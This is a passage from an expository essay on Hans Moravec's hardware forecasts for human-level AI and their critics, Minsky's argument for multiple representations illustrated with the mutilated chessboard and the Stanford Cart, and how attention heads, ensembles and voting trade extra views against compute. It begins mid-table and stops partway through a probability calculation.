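| 1974, as recalled in 2004 | 1 trillion | A national project on the scale of Apollo, a few billion dollars | About ten years |
| 1976 | 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | About 1986 |
| End of the 1970s, as recalled in 2004 | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 20 years |
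| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars | Within a decade |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | About $1,000 | 2020s |

These dates, including 2010, are forecasts for hardware, not for human-level AI. Moravec expected human-level robots later. In *Mind Children* he expected them to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. The headline of a 1995 *Wired* profile, listed in Elon University's database of predictions, gives 2040.

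The table shows Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rising tenfold with each new method, but these increases changed his dates less than one might expect. When the price of computing halves every 18 months, as he found for the 1980s, a tenfold error in the estimate shifts the date by only five years. The larger change was in how much he expected people to spend. He first hoped for a national project, then for a supercomputer, and when neither came he based his dates on when the hardware would be cheap enough for ordinary use.

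### When the hardware arrived

The 1976 forecast failed badly. According to Moravec's later figures, supercomputers in 1990 did a billion calculations a second, a thousandth of what he had hoped a million dollars would buy in 1986. The first machine to pass a trillion was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 1996. Moravec had expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, but by his later account, the price of equivalent computing power fell less than a hundredfold, from a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s.

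His later forecasts were much more accurate. For each threshold, the following table lists the first supercomputer to pass it on the standard Linpack benchmark and a consumer graphics card whose theoretical peak speed passed it. The table includes graphics cards because researchers train and run neural networks on the same kind of chip.

| Operations per second | First supercomputer | Graphics card and launch price |
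|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | ASCI Red, 1996 | AMD Radeon HD 4870, 2008, $299 |
| 10 trillion | Earth Simulator, 2002 | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, 2017, $699 |
| 100 trillion | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia RTX 5090, 2025, $1,999 |

The 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true several years early. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. The forecast for personal computers came true about thirteen years early, if a graphics card counts. Blue Gene/L met the 1998 forecast for supercomputers three years early. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* puts $1,000 of 1998 at about $2,229 in today's money, so the $1,999 card of 2025 also comes close to the $1,000 target, although its price doesn't include the computer it needs.

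However, the two columns of that table measure different things. Linpack uses numbers of 64 binary digits, while the figures for the cards are theoretical peaks for 32-digit numbers. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need less space and power, so a chip can hold more of them. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 does about 105 trillion operations a second on 32-digit numbers, but only about 1.6 trillion on 64-digit ones. For four-digit numbers, Nvidia advertises more than 3,000 trillion, counting a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Depending on the precision, the same card can therefore be about sixty times too slow for Moravec's target or thirty times faster than the target requires. The lower precisions seem fairer to him, because his yardstick was a program working on the brightness of points in a picture, which does not need 64 digits, and because many neural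 networks run well on short numbers.

The shortfall in memory is more serious. Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the human brain would take 100 million megabytes of memory as well as 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes of fast memory, about a three-thousandth of that amount. No cheap machine yet meets his full specification.

Performance also improved more slowly than Moravec expected. In 1998 he thought it was doubling every twelve months, and he saw signs in his graph that the doubling time would get even shorter. Between the graphics cards of 2017 and 2025, the number of 32-bit operations per dollar doubled only about every four and a half years. His date still held because he had left a margin and because chip designers made up part of the difference by using shorter numbers and building circuits specifically for neural networks.

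### From fast hardware to intelligence

Getting the hardware date right does not show that hardware of that speed produces intelligence. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations per second in 2002 and a hundred trillion in 2005, and no human-level AI followed. This is weaker evidence against Moravec than it seems, because he had predicted that nobody would use such machines to build one. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar asset to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. He expected human-level AI only after such computing power became cheap, which happened later.

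Moravec's positive evidence was that programs had gained new abilities as computers reached particular speeds. At 1 MIPS they could follow a white line, at 100 MIPS they could follow a road, and at 10,000 MIPS they could find three-dimensional objects in clutter. He admitted that the data became sparse at that point. By his estimate, human equivalence required 10,000 times more speed, and all his examples involved perception. Extending the series to all human thought assumes that the rest of the brain does the same sort of work as the visual system.

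Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, attacked this kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the brain and an artificial system use computation in different ways, so we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI must arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation needed depends on the algorithm, which nobody knew. His first example was Moravec, who he said had predicted human-level AI for about 2010.

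The date is a mistake, since in *Mind Children* Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the speed in 2010. Yudkowsky's general argument is stronger. It works well against Moravec's 1976 estimate, which counted neurons switching and compared them with computer instructions, but less well against the retina estimate. For that estimate, Moravec took existing programs and asked how many instructions they used to do what a piece of nerve tissue does. The comparison with wattage has no equivalent step. Yudkowsky's objection does apply to the extrapolation from the retina to the rest of the brain, for which there were no programs to compare.

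Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that biological estimates can set rough bounds on the likely date, even if they cannot identify the year. Evolution produced one design that works, so a machine with much more computing power than the brain should at least be able to run something equally good. This supports the later end of the range, provided that people can find the design. It does not show that a machine with much less power would fail, so it does not count against McCarthy's belief that a small, clever program could be enough.

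The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in *The New York Review of Books* in 1990, had a deeper objection. He had recently argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* that conscious understanding is not computation at all, which would mean that no number of operations per second is enough. His main argument uses the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of rules covering basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding must go beyond any set of rules.

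The usual reply is that mathematicians see only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, which a computer can also prove. To drop that condition, they would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and people make mistakes. Penrose may still be right about consciousness, but Moravec was forecasting what machines would be able to do.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that if the protein structures inside neurons also compute, the brain may perform about 10^27 operations per second, ten trillion times more than Moravec's highest estimate. Moravec had already listed the assumption that the processing happens in neurons and their connections in 1976, and said that no widely accepted evidence pointed to chemical computing instead. His retina calculation is a better answer to Penrose, because a program can detect the same edges as the retina with about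 100 instructions each, whatever happens inside the retina's cells.

### A lifetime of computing

Moravec's estimate covers the compute needed to run a system. Neural networks also need compute for training, usually far more than they use to answer a question. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether running compute or training compute is the better comparison with animal intelligence.

A person of about thirty has lived for a billion (10^9) seconds. At 10^14 operations per second, their brain has performed 10^23 operations in that time, including all those it used to grow up and learn. The 1988 estimate gives a total of 10^22.

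OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about three of these lifetimes. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its 2024 model, Llama 3.1, or 380 lifetimes. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, or 5,000 lifetimes. Instructions and FLOP are different units, but no plausible conversion between them removes a difference of that size.

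GPT-3 plainly could not match an adult, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of 2020. People also begin life with a brain shaped by evolution, and the lifetime figure leaves out whatever computing that took. Moravec believed most of the brain's detail comes from learning, because the human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify the links among 100 billion neurons. But a short set of instructions can be very valuable and very hard to find, as Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simulating evolution suggest.

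Systems that write fluently have needed much more computation to train than a human brain performs in a lifetime, but less computing power to run than Moravec expected of a human-level machine. A network of this type performs roughly two operations per link for each word or piece of a word it writes. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion links, so at ten pieces a second, which is faster than most people talk, it needs about eight trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

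Moravec anticipated part of this. In 1998 he wrote that computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one in a robot, would process large training sets and distil the results into programs that the manufacturer could copy into every robot. If the robot's computer runs at 10^14 operations per second, the factory's runs at 10^17 and does about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is between the amounts used to train GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. But his forecasts left out the factory computer and dated human equivalence by the price of the robot's computer. If he had included training, his estimate of the computing power needed would have been higher, and a few companies would have paid for the extra computing instead of every buyer.

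### Language before robots

Moravec is best known for observing that computers do arithmetic far better than people, but for decades could not recognise a face or cross a room as well as a small child. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* explains that the brain as a whole is not a general-purpose computer and that one has to look at what it evolved to do. Moravec rated the brain at 100 million MIPS for that work, and at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second, for general calculation.

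This also shows how much a single figure for the brain's computing power leaves out. A machine can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, so it doesn't catch up with them at any single moment. Moravec knew this, but he still expected robots to progress in the order of animal evolution, reaching the abilities of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey and then a human. He estimated that a 100-MIPS robot had the mental power of a housefly, and in 2004 he compared the billion operations per second in his company's self-navigating vehicles to the brain of a guppy.

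Language models did not follow that order. They learned to write essays, program and reason while, as *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* observes, robots still struggled with ordinary physical tasks. Moravec was right that movement is harder for machines than abstract reasoning. But he had expected robots that perceive and act to converge with reasoning programs from traditional AI, and language models instead came to reason fluently without a robot's body.

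Computing power cannot explain the difference, because robotics laboratories could buy the same chips. A likelier reason is that people had already published enormous amounts of text, while nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt. If that is right, the order in which the two abilities arrived depended partly on data, although hardware affected when either became affordable to build.

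### What Moravec said in 2026

Moravec gave few interviews after the early 2000s. In 2026, when he was 77 and retired, his wife helped a journalist from *New York* magazine arrange one. He was spending much of his time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, spaceships and AI.

Moravec did not think he had been too optimistic, though accounts of his reply differ slightly. According to Handley, he said that technology was advancing even faster than expected and that the turning point could come sooner than many people imagine. Huxiu reports him as saying that AI is broadly on track and will not take much longer. He was more reserved about robots, saying that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s.

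Moravec admitted to a larger error about method. He had expected modules written by people and, like most of his colleagues, had dismissed neural networks, which Geoffrey Hinton was developing in the 1980s on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. He thought they imitated the outward form of a brain that nobody understood, like a bamboo copy of an airport that brings no aeroplanes. ChatGPT's success surprised him. McCarthy had doubted Moravec in 1976 for a similar reason, that adding computing power to a method cannot produce intelligence without an understanding of what intelligence requires.

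His 1998 paper shows that he was closer to the answer than he remembered. He described how programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn typestyles from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec concluded that learning would matter more as computers grew more powerful, because learning programs can adjust large numbers of parameters better than overworked programmers can.

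## The argument for examining information in several ways

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, asked why programs could rival specialists yet fail at things small children find easy. He thought it was because most programs had only one way of handling a problem. The case against Moravec draws on this explanation.

*Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) answers people who believe that machines will never think. In 1991, Minsky was arguing with researchers who wanted to build AI entirely from logical rules or entirely from neural networks. He was not replying to Moravec in either case.

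### Minsky's case for several representations

In Minsky's example, a child can recognise five things by counting them, by matching them one to one against a standard set, by seeing a group of two and a group of three, or by noticing a familiar shape such as a pentagon. Minsky thought it foolish to ask which of these is the real meaning of five. Each works in different situations, and a child who knows all of them can switch when one fails. Mathematicians prefer a single chain of definitions because one mistake breaks the whole chain, which makes the mistake easy to notice, but a mind has to keep working despite its mistakes.

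By 1991 he had a general argument:

1. Every way of representing knowledge makes some things easy to find and others hard.
2. Everyday problems are too varied for any one representation to suit them all.
3. A program with only one representation has nothing to fall back on when it gets stuck.
4. A program with common sense therefore needs several representations of the same thing, and some knowledge of when to switch between them.

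Minsky illustrated the first step with logic. One can express the claim that at least two of four statements are true by listing all six pairs and saying that both members of some pair are true. Written that way, it looks nothing like the claim that at least three are true, which takes a list of four triples. In a notation that counts true statements, the two claims differ by a single digit. The first notation also quickly becomes much longer than the second. It needs a list of 184,756 combinations to say that at least ten of twenty statements are true.

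*Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) describes a 1993 interview in which Minsky illustrated the third step with a broken television. The owner checks the plug and perhaps slaps the set. If neither works, the physical problem becomes the social one of finding somebody who can repair it quickly and cheaply. Minsky thought the brain had more or less solved the problem of organising methods that each fail fairly often.

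Minsky's evidence was mostly how people seem to think, which is a weakness because he also warned in the 1982 essay that most of what people believe about their own minds is guesswork. The second step has limits too, as he acknowledged. In 1961, James Slagle wrote a program that solved college calculus problems with only about a hundred facts and got an A on an MIT exam. Narrow expertise can apparently require only a few methods, but Minsky's claim was about common sense.

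He also underestimated neural networks. In an interview with *Discover* about his book *The Emotion Machine*, he said that neural networks and statistical methods were making little progress because they were "fairly simple", and that no machine could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reader. Language models, which are large neural networks, now do this easily. Their success counts against the view that designers must build in several representations by hand, but it doesn't show that one representation is enough, since a network may form several as it learns.

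### Knowledge and machinery

Minsky's argument is consistent with machines needing large amounts of data. He told Discover that people solve problems by drawing on perhaps 50 million pieces of common-sense knowledge and finding the five or ten most relevant to the situation. The largest project he mentioned, which Douglas Lenat had run in Texas since 1984, had collected a couple of million. At twenty words each, 50 million pieces would come to a billion words. Companies now train language models on trillions of words, but Minsky thought of the pieces as a supply of useful analogies, not as raw text.

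Minsky knew that using several methods also requires hardware. In 1988 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert pointed out that a network working on two unrelated tasks at once has to be split in two. If each half is then split between two tasks, each task gets at most a quarter of the network. In 1991 Minsky wrote that conventional computers have similar limits and that the only remedy is more hardware. Trying methods one after another avoids dividing the machine, but it takes longer whenever the first choice is wrong.

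### What "several ways" can mean

People use the phrase for three different things, with different effects on the amount of computing.

The same facts about a problem can be represented in different forms, as when a student tackles a geometry question with a drawing and then with algebra. The second form adds no information, but solving the problem with it may take far less work.

Several viewpoints on one scene add information. A program can calculate how far away objects are from how much they shift between two photographs taken from different places, but it has to process both photographs.

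Combining several independent attempts at a question helps because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. This takes three times the effort, and it doesn't help if all three share the same misconception.

Minsky was mainly concerned with representations. The most famous example of a new representation saving work is a puzzle that McCarthy set for computers.

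### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? There are 108 places to put a domino, and about 10^27 ways to choose 31 of them. Any sensible program avoids most of these by rejecting dominoes that overlap, but it must still examine a great many partial arrangements.

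Looking at the colours of the squares answers the question immediately. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each, so no arrangement works.

McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, expressed the puzzle as logical statements giving the possible positions of a domino on each square. He could not see how to turn the counting argument into a guide for the proof programs of the time, and conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for them. He meant the problem as a challenge to people who thought efficient general methods would be enough to prove significant theorems.

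Researchers now test programs on larger versions of the mutilated chessboard, with n squares on each side. They usually give the problem to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of constraints. Most such solvers rely on resolution, a rule that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Mathematicians have proved that all resolution proofs for the mutilated chessboard grow exponentially with the size of the board.

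*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) reports that standard methods got no further than a 20 by 20 board in 1,000 seconds. In *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), Bryant, Battleman and Heule report that Kissat, a leading general-purpose solver, needs more than 65 million proof steps at that size. If adding one to n only doubled the work, a computer a million times faster would get from n = 20 to about n = 40.

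Better methods get much further. The 2021 experiments reached n = 340 by working across the board one column at a time and keeping a compact record of how dominoes could extend into the next column. Bryant and colleagues went beyond n = 1,000 by adding a form of the colour count:

1. Suppose the missing corners are black. The first column then has one more white square than black.
2. Each vertical domino covers one square of each colour. Of the dominoes that stick out into the second column, one more must therefore start on white than on black.
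3. The same surplus passes from column to column.
4. In the last column, which is also missing a black corner, two white squares are left over, and nothing may stick out over the edge.

A program doesn't need the full count. Suppose each domino scores 1 if it starts on black and 2 if it starts on white. If *a* dominoes start on black and *a* + 1 on white, the total is 3*a* + 2, which always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, and tracking that remainder is enough to reach the contradiction. With this method, the proof for a 140 by 140 board takes about a million steps, roughly a sixty-fifth of what Kissat needed for a 20 by 20 board, even though the larger board has 49 times the area.

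To do this, the solver must also be allowed to define new variables that stand for the running count, because the original variables describe only individual dominoes and resolution alone cannot introduce others.

This strongly supports the premise that intelligence depends on how a system examines information as well as how much it processes. It gives less support to the idea of combining several representations, because counting colours is enough to solve this puzzle. A small change to the puzzle illustrates Minsky's point better. If we remove the two squares next to one corner of a full board, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the isolated corner. A program that only counts colours can never detect this, but one that lists the possible placements detects it immediately.

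McCarthy also picked a problem already known to have a short proof. Nobody knows how many of the problems AI must solve have such a shortcut, and Moravec never denied that some do.

### Nine pictures for every metre

Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, used several viewpoints. It sent television pictures by radio to a KL-10 computer, where a program worked out distances by comparing them. Some other research robots measured distance with lasers instead. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, Moravec (1980) describes the Cart's approach as using "less hardware and more computation".

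At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. The program chose distinctive points in the middle picture and searched for them in the other eight. A nearby object shifts more between pictures than a distant one, so the size of the shift gives the distance. The pictures at the two ends of the track are eight times as far apart as neighbouring ones, so an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance only an eighth as much.

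The search often found the wrong point, so Moravec used all 36 pairs of pictures, each of which gave an estimate of the distance. For each estimate, the program added a small bell-shaped curve to a graph. The curve was narrower for more precise pairs and larger for higher-confidence matches. The program then took the graph's highest peak as the distance.

Suppose only three of the eight matches are right. With the middle picture, they make four good pictures, and so six pairs whose estimates agree. The other thirty estimates mostly scatter. Moravec found that two or three correct matches were usually enough to outweigh the mistakes. The Cart was therefore also making several attempts at one answer, although the 36 estimates were not independent, since a single bad match spoiled eight of them.

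Another part of the program lacked this repetition. After the Cart had moved about a metre, the program looked for the same points again to work out how far the Cart had gone. This time it compared only the two middle pictures, with one match for each point. Moravec reports that measuring distance from nine pictures caused few problems, while this single comparison was prone to error. On an outdoor run, it misjudged the Cart's movements so badly that the map showed the same obstacles in two places and blocked a path that was clear. Contrasting the two methods is not quite fair, because a point is harder to recognise after a metre's drive than after the camera slides a few centimetres. Still, the result supports the premise that a program can do things with several views that it cannot do with one.

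### What the extra pictures cost

With two pictures instead of nine, the Cart could have found the distance to each point with one search instead of eight. It took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre, and about five hours to finish a 20-metre course. Comparing viewpoints took only part of that time. Moravec estimated that about a third of the time went on getting good pictures from a poor digitiser, the device that turned the television signal into numbers, and perhaps half the rest on repetitive arithmetic with arrays of numbers. But digitising nine pictures also takes longer than digitising two.

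The delays caused further mistakes outdoors, where shadows moved by as much as half a metre between stops and the program often chose their sharp edges as points to track. A faster computer would have reduced this error without any change to the algorithm.

Extra viewpoints were much less help with plain surfaces. The program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but about half the time it missed trees and rocks that Moravec had made from white cardboard. It worked by matching small patches of detail, and a blank surface has none. Excessive caution also contributed to the failures. Before every collision, the program had correctly located a few points on the obstacle, then discarded them because it could not match them after the next move. SRI's robot Shakey, by contrast, worked among plain blocks and found them by their edges, usually from a single viewpoint. Moravec suggested that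 combining the two methods might work better than using either alone, which is much the same as Minsky's argument for representations that make up for each other's gaps.

Adding edges would have taken more computing, since finding them in a detailed scene requires a lot of it. Moravec wrote that the program was already so slow that slowing it further to improve it was "just about out of the question". Here the shortage of computing power was itself an obstacle to examining the scene in several ways, as he had complained in the 1970s.

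Some additional information, however, took little computation to use. The program already had a rough prediction of where each set of motor commands would take the Cart, but it did not use that prediction when selecting which matched points to rely on. Moravec later added the prediction as one more point, with a heavy weight. When he ran the program again on the outdoor pictures, almost all the errors in position disappeared. Eight more pictures might have achieved the same result, but with much more computation.

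The colour count made the chessboard problem smaller, but a new representation can also increase the work. In the 1990s Moravec began to map rooms as dense three-dimensional grids instead of flat maps or scattered points. *Robot Spatial Perception* reports that this produced 100 to 1,000 times as much good map data as earlier systems, and showed the shapes of objects down to about 10 centimetres. A room six metres square and three metres high contains 108,000 cells of that size, thirty times as many as a flat map of its floor. The grid improved the robot's maps by giving the computer more to store and update.

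### Who finds the new representation?

In all these cases, people found the useful way to examine the problem. The colouring argument was already well known when McCarthy wrote his memo, and Bryant and colleagues put the remainder count into their proofs by hand. Moravec learned what the Cart lacked by studying its failures. Minsky's own account also leaves this step unexplained. He told Discover that people find the few relevant memories among 50 million by "some unknown system".

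A program that can define new variables still needs a way to choose which ones to define. If 108 variables record whether each possible domino position is filled or empty, there are 23,112 ways to define a new variable that is true only when two different positions are each in a specified state. There are more than 10^43 possible sequences of ten such definitions. Without something to guide the choice, the search for a good representation can be as hopeless as the search it was meant to replace.

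AI systems can now supply some of that guidance. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, gave AI coding agents examples from 189 families of SAT problems and asked them to write a new solver for each family. Writing a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. On a score that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved problems, the best solvers for each family did about five times better on average than the strongest of four recent competition winners, even counting the time needed to check the new solvers' answers.

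One specialist agent in the study by Green and colleagues recognised that the formulas in its family described placing rooks on a chessboard. It could then show by counting that they had no solution, because they required more rooks than the board's rows could hold. But the agents' solvers had to write proofs in one of three existing languages, and the language affects which arguments a solver can state directly. The people who designed those languages had therefore already done part of the work of finding the representation.

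Green and colleagues found that the agents recognised what kind of problem a list of constraints had come from and applied published methods, rather than inventing new algorithms. This is useful because choosing the right known method is the ability Minsky thought most programs lacked. About 81% of the specialists used more than one strategy, and 93% chose their procedure according to the structure they detected. A general-purpose solver that combined more than a hundred early specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. It resembles the kind of machine Minsky wanted, with many narrow methods and a way to choose among them, but its knowledge came from a language model trained on a vast amount of text.

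## Several views in current AI systems: what they add and what they cost

Language models examine every sentence in several ways at once. They are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer of a transformer contains several "heads", which compare the same words by different criteria. Other systems average the outputs of several networks, take a vote among several answers, or have several models debate. All these systems use some version of Minsky's idea, so researchers can measure how much the extra views help and how much computing power they use. A few of these methods save computing power, but most need more.

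### How attention heads work

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original network. Attention is the step that updates a word's list with information from the other words. The original network had eight heads in each layer, and each head worked as follows:

1. The head multiplies a word's 512 numbers by three learned tables to produce three shorter lists of 64 numbers. These are the query (what information the word needs), the key (what kind of information it has) and the value (the information itself).
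2. To compare two words, the head multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match.
3. It divides the totals by eight to keep them in a workable range, then converts them into weights that add up to one.
4. It uses those weights to average the values of all the words.

The layer then joins the eight results into one list of 512 numbers and mixes them with another learned table.

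Because each head has its own tables, different heads find different matches. In one example from Vaswani and colleagues, two heads appeared to link the word "its" to the noun it stood for. A single head can return only one average, so if a verb needs information from both its subject and its object, the head has to blend them. Using two heads can keep that information separate.

Eight heads of 64 numbers take about as much computation as one head of 512, so the number of heads can change while the compute stays about the same. Vaswani and colleagues tested different numbers of heads on English-to-German translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person, from 0 to 100.

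| Heads | Numbers per head | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 |

Going from one head to eight gained 0.9 points for almost no extra compute. A network with more than three times as many links and three times as many training steps gained only another 0.6. Here, a better way of examining the same sentence substituted for computing power. The gain from adding heads was limited, though, because with 32 heads each had too few numbers to compare words well.

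A network can also get several views one after another, through successive layers. *Multi-head or Single-head?* (2021) compared a network of six layers and eight heads with one of 48 layers and a single head, both with about 63 million links. The single-head network scored 28.4, against 27.9 for the eight-head network, but was harder to train. Layers have to run one after another, whereas heads can run side by side, so multiple heads are appealing partly because they suit chips that do many calculations at once.

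### Why many heads are redundant

Engineers can remove many heads from a finished network without harming it. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off the heads of a translation network one at a time. In the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and for four of those eight, switching the head off improved the translations. Most layers needed only one head, but leaving one head in the last layer that draws on the source sentence took more than 13 points off the network's BLEU score of 36. Across the whole network, they could remove about 20% of the heads before performance dropped noticeably, and about 40% in BERT, a language network from Google.

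A head that a finished network doesn't need may still have helped during training. When Michel and colleagues repeated the test at successive stages of training a smaller network, the heads mattered about equally at first, and some became dispensable only later.

Some of the larger savings researchers report are less impressive than they sound. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites an experiment that kept 92% of a network's translation performance with 17% of its heads. But the 2017 network built with a single head scored only 3.5% below its eight-head counterpart, so losing 8% is a lot.

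Heads can also look redundant because a test measures only one ability. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model then predicted text slightly better, though on the same benchmark used to identify the redundant heads. But it reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised passages, which suggests that some of the "redundant" heads were helping to store text.

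This fits a theory about why designers use so many heads. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, found that extra heads help even when each word has only one other word to find, so their benefit doesn't come only from letting a word look at several others at once, which is the usual explanation. A layer must store many pairings in a limited set of numbers, so the pairings overlap and cause false matches. Dividing the same numbers among more heads leaves each head with fewer pairings to store, which reduces false matches. Adler proved this for simplified models and confirmed it in experiments with single layers. If this also explains large models, heads are useful partly because they store pairings separately, which differs somewhat from Minsky's idea of viewpoints that make up for one another's gaps.

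### What extra heads cost now

In the 2017 network, adding heads made each one narrower. Many newer models keep the width of each head fixed, so adding heads adds computation. In small-scale experiments for its model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% (*K2 Technical Report*, 2025). Going from 64 heads to 128 in the full model would have increased the compute needed to run it on a text of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by 83%. Moonshot chose 64, half as many as the similar model DeepSeek-V3. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same number, also to save compute when running the model.

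Heads take up memory too, because the model has to keep every head's keys and values for all the earlier words. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) proposed giving each head its own queries but having all heads share one set of keys and values. The results were only slightly worse than with separate heads, and much better than with fewer or narrower heads. Heads seem to be able to use different queries on the same stored information without losing much.

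Extra heads can still be worth the added compute in other parts of a network. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) uses them for routing, which lets each layer vary how much it takes from the layers before it. Eight heads added 0.5% to 1.2% to the compute, while an ordinary network would have needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. On one body of text, however, a single routing head gave nearly all of the gain. On another, a single head made the largest network worse than one without routing, while eight heads kept the full benefit. Sixteen heads did worse than one in the main experiments.

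### Reading the same text in different words

A more literal way to examine information from several sides is to train a model on several versions of the same text. Moonshot had a language model rewrite factual passages in different styles and from different perspectives. It then trained an early version of Kimi K2 in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Correct answers |
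|---|---|
| The original, read ten times | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version, read ten times | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions, each read once | 28.9% |

All three models trained on about the same amount of text, so the gain did not come from a longer training run. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from varied presentations of the same facts than from repetition. But the first rewrite accounts for 3.6 of the 5.2 points, perhaps because the rewritten text was clearer. Only the last 1.5 points come from variety. Rewriting also takes compute, since a language model has to produce every version. Moonshot rewrote each of its large collections at most twice for the final model.

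### Averaging separately trained networks

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Even if the networks have the same design, learn from the same data, and differ only in their random starting settings, the average is usually more accurate than any one of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain this by the structure of the data. A picture of a car, for instance, may show headlights, wheels and windows, any of which is enough to identify it. They illustrate the theory with a thought experiment in which each class of image has two such features:

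1. In 80% of the images both features are visible. In 10% only the first is visible, and in another 10% only the second.
2. A network happens to learn one feature first, which lets it classify 90% of the training images correctly.
3. It memorises the remaining 10% one by one. Too few images are left to teach it the other feature.
4. When it meets a new image that shows only the other feature, it has to guess.

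A second network may learn the feature that the first one missed. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 1 in 512. On an image that shows only one feature, the networks that learned it give the right class a high score and the others give every class a low score, so the right class has the highest average.

On this account, the extra information was already in the data, but a single network did not learn it because it could classify the training images without it. That supports the premise that several views can capture information that one misses. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that ten separately trained image networks recognised cars in different ways, as the theory predicts. The theory remains a "possible explanation", as *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) puts it, and applies only where the data contain several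 features that are each sufficient for classification.

The improvement takes a lot of compute. In the figures that Vaswani and colleagues collected, an ensemble of several copies of ConvS2S, an earlier translation system, used eight times the training compute of a single copy and raised its English-to-German score from 25.2 to 26.4. The larger transformer, a newer design, scored 28.4 as a single network with less than a third of the ensemble's training compute.

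Engineers can reduce the computation an ensemble needs by distillation, in which they train one new network to imitate the ensemble's scores. Those scores contain more information than the correct labels. If the ensemble rates a picture as 90% car and 10% cat, perhaps because the headlights look like eyes, the new network learns something about headlights that the label "car" leaves out. Afterwards only the new network has to run, but engineers still have to train the ensemble first, so distillation is most useful when a system has to answer many questions.

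### Voting among several answers

A single model can also give several answers to the same question, because it picks its words partly at random. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

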